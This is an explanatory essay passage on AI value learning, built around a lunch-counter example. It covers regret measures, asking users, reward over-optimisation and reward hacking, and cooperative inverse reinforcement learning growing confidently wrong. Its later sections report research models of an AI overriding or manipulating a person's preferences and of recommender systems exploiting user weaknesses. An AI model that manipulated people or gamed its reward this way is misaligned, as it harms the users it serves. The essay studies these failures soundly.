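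The observer also assumed how much is at stake under each hypothesis. Her choices don't determine the unit of utility under either one, so the observer can't infer from them that the salad lover cares five times as much as the crisps lover. If the observer had assigned salad a utility of 2 instead of 5, both systems would have ordered crisps.

A cautious system could use a rule that doesn't need probabilities. It could choose the policy with the best worst case. Here that policy is letting her choose, which gives her at least 0.7. Or it could minimise the largest possible regret, the loss compared with the best policy for her true values. The largest regret is 5 for crisps, 1 for salad and 3.5 for letting her choose, so this rule selects salad. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the second rule to language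 models, and also mentions the common alternative of training several reward models and combining them. These models can share a mistake, however. If they are all trained on the assumption that people usually choose what they want, they will all score crisps highest.

Regret is also a poor measure of danger because it doesn't show whether an AI system leaves someone worse off than having no system. A system that orders her second-best lunch and one that burns down her kitchen both cause regret, but only the second leaves her worse off. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore compares performance with a *baseline value*, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. The paper also defines an *orthogonal value*, which is roughly what the world would be worth in a very simple arrangement unrelated to anyone's preferences. An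 outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

In the table, the baseline is letting her choose. Ordering crisps is worse than the baseline if she likes salad, and ordering salad is worse if she likes crisps. A system that must not risk making her worse off under either hypothesis therefore can't order for her. This is safe, but she gets no benefit from the system.

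### Asking

The remaining option is to ask her. Suppose the first observer's system asks which dish she prefers, and she answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. It should order whatever she says, because even at a probability of 0.9 for crisps, an answer of "salad" makes salad the better bet at these stakes. The expected value per lunch rises from 0.90 to

0.9 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.12.

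Asking is therefore worthwhile if it inconveniences her by less than 0.22 per lunch, and one answer may apply to many lunches. Her answer doesn't help if she is right only half the time.

In machine learning, asking again during training can also limit over-optimisation. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one language model to write short stories and another to plan experiments. A stronger language model stood in for a human expert. When they trained against a weaker model's grades alone, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred steps. At best, this training achieved 8 per cent of the improvement they could get by training on the expert's own scores for stories, and 39 per cent for experiment plans.

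They then collected new written feedback from the expert at intervals and retrained the grader on it. For stories, this achieved about 80 per cent of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of the improvement with three times fewer. For experiment plans, it achieved all of the improvement with ten times fewer. The timing matters because the researchers found over-optimisation difficult to undo. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that repeatedly retraining reward models slows over-optimisation, but by less each time.

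Frequent checks with light penalties may also work better than rare checks with heavy ones. Wang and colleagues sometimes replaced the proxy's score with the gold score during training and penalised the model for any large gap between the two. With the average penalty held constant, checking 20 per cent of answers instead of 2 per cent raised the share of comparisons that the model won by about four percentage points, and rare, heavy penalties were hardly better than none.

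In all these experiments, the expert or gold model is right by definition, but a real person may have the same bias when she answers questions as when she chooses lunch.

### When asking goes wrong

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* gives an AI system a goal that includes asking a person what she wants. It treats the two as players in a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The system tries to maximise that reward while inferring what it is from her actions. This gives the system a reason to let her correct it or switch it off, since her choice to do so is evidence about what she wants. That reason weakens as the system becomes more certain of what she wants, even if it is wrong.

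The method assumes that the person plays the game optimally. It can tolerate slips, but circular preferences can make it confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a woman offered two flavours of ice cream always takes vanilla over chocolate, chocolate over mint, and mint over vanilla. When offered all three, she takes vanilla a sixth of the time, chocolate a third of the time and mint half the time. The system considers two hypotheses equally likely. Chocolate is worth 10 and mint 5 under the first, and these values are swapped under the second. Vanilla is worth 0 under both. Offering all three flavours carries a penalty 1 greater than offering two.

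Under either hypothesis, an optimal player who can choose between chocolate and mint will get a flavour worth 10, so the system gains nothing by paying extra to offer vanilla as well. It offers chocolate and mint, she takes chocolate, and it infers with near certainty that chocolate is her favourite. More choices between the same two flavours only strengthen this inference. She would have taken mint most often if offered all three flavours, and vanilla, which the system treats as worthless, if offered only chocolate and vanilla.

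The estimate converges because the system has stopped offering choices that would contradict it. This can happen even if the system can accurately predict what the person would choose from every menu, because the method still treats her choices as optimal. For a similar reason, if she gives up on a puzzle she couldn't solve without a hint, the system may infer that she never wanted to solve it. If giving hints carries any penalty, the system will then never give her one.

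### Changing the person to fit the reward

An AI system can also influence the choices that it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements, then infer from the sales that people really like the products. They describe a simple model of a system that can *override* what a person wants. The system either leaves her alone or changes her so that she perfectly pursues a different reward function that it picks.

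The system must then decide which reward function counts. It is nearly certain that her original one still does, but gives a small probability ε to the possibility that whatever she pursues after the change is what she really wants. Let V be the value of leaving her alone, if she already pursues her original goals perfectly. Let Vₐ be the value of her new behaviour by the new reward function, and W its value by the original one. Overriding her has the higher expected value if

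εVₐ + (1 − ε)W > V.

Suppose the best lunch she can get at the counter is worth 0.5 to her. The system could make her care only about taking a napkin with the lunch she would have ordered anyway. This is always possible, so it is worth 1 by the new reward function, while the trouble of taking the napkin lowers the value of lunch by the original one to 0.499. If ε is 1 per cent, overriding her has an expected value of

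0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499 = 0.504,

which is slightly better than leaving her alone. The system is almost sure that her love of napkins doesn't count, but changing her is so cheap that the small chance is worth taking.

The case for overriding her is stronger if she makes mistakes. If she really wants salad but takes crisps 70 per cent of the time, a system that made her always choose salad would improve her lunches by her original standards. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of an earlier argument that a robot serving an irrational person shouldn't always obey her. They define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her behaviour has high regret by her own reward function. Forcing her to eat salad therefore doesn't count as overriding, even though leaving her to eat crisps does. They admit that their model doesn't include ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination,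 so a designer who wants the system to respect her freedom to choose badly would have to add that as a separate requirement.

### Learning people's mistakes first

Knowing how people go wrong also makes them easier to exploit. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates systems that choose one video a day from 1,000 and earn a reward if the user watches it to the end. Each user has five preferences, such as a taste for certain storylines, and five weaknesses, such as one for cliffhangers. Users are more likely to finish a video that matches either, but only matching their preferences makes it worth watching.

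A system that maximised viewing with full information about the user got its videos watched about 77 per cent of the time, but the user's average score was −2.4, worse than if they had done something else. A system that always picked the video the user would most enjoy got its videos watched only about 46 per cent of the time, but gave the user an average score of about +3. Among the systems that maximised viewing, one that started with information only about the user's preferences did the least harm at first, and one that started with information only about the user's weaknesses did the most. As these two systems learned the rest, the user's average score under both moved towards −2.4.

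The model treats preferences and weaknesses alike except in how they affect the user's enjoyment, so the ordering follows almost directly from its design. The ordering is still relevant to value learning. Gorman and Armstrong point out that developers will probably find the right assumptions about human values by trial and error, and that the system will pursue something else until they do. They conclude that the system should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. Without a model of human error, developers would have to rely on choices in which people rarely make mistakes, or on what people say they want.

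### What developers do now

AI developers fall well short of ambitious value learning, because they do not try to infer anyone's complete value function. Wang and colleagues examined published versions of three series of open language models from successive stages of training. The models learned first from example conversations, then from preferences between answers, and finally from tasks whose results a program could check. Training on preferences raised the share of answers with formatting such as lists by 15 to 24 percentage points in all three series, and the final stage barely changed it. One of Wang and colleagues' own proxies also overrated formatting more than anything else.

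A reward model fitted to many people's comparisons tends to rank answers by how often they win, which may not match what any particular user wants. Developers also write principles for their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which include guidance on when to refuse a request and when to ask what the user means. Neither document claims to cover everything a user values. Such principles can limit the damage from a bad reward model, for example by forbidding invented facts. But a developer who trains a second model to judge whether answers follow the principles has created another score that can be over-optimised.

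### Whether to maximise preferences at all

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue that maximising human preferences is the wrong target. They say that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, and that some values may have no common scale, in which case no utility function can represent them all. They also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

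This suits the lunch counter quite well. A good waiter doesn't need to know what the woman ultimately wants. He tells her what is on the menu, answers her questions and brings what she orders, without wafting the smell of the fryer towards her. The standards can still leave hard cases open. If she asks him to bring "whatever I'd like best", he again has to infer her preferences to choose between crisps and salad.

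The best case for keeping an explicit value function is that it can guide a system when nobody knows what to do. For example, a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer could still reward a system for curing it. Marklund and colleagues see great danger in objectives that reward outcomes, but they accept that much of the promise of superintelligence depends on them.

An explicit function also makes some errors easier to find. Wang and colleagues discovered that one proxy overrated formatting by removing the formatting from an answer and scoring it again. A system can also use a value function without maximising it. The system at the lunch counter could put crisps at the top of the menu, say why, and leave the ordering to the woman, who can still ask for salad if the inference is wrong.
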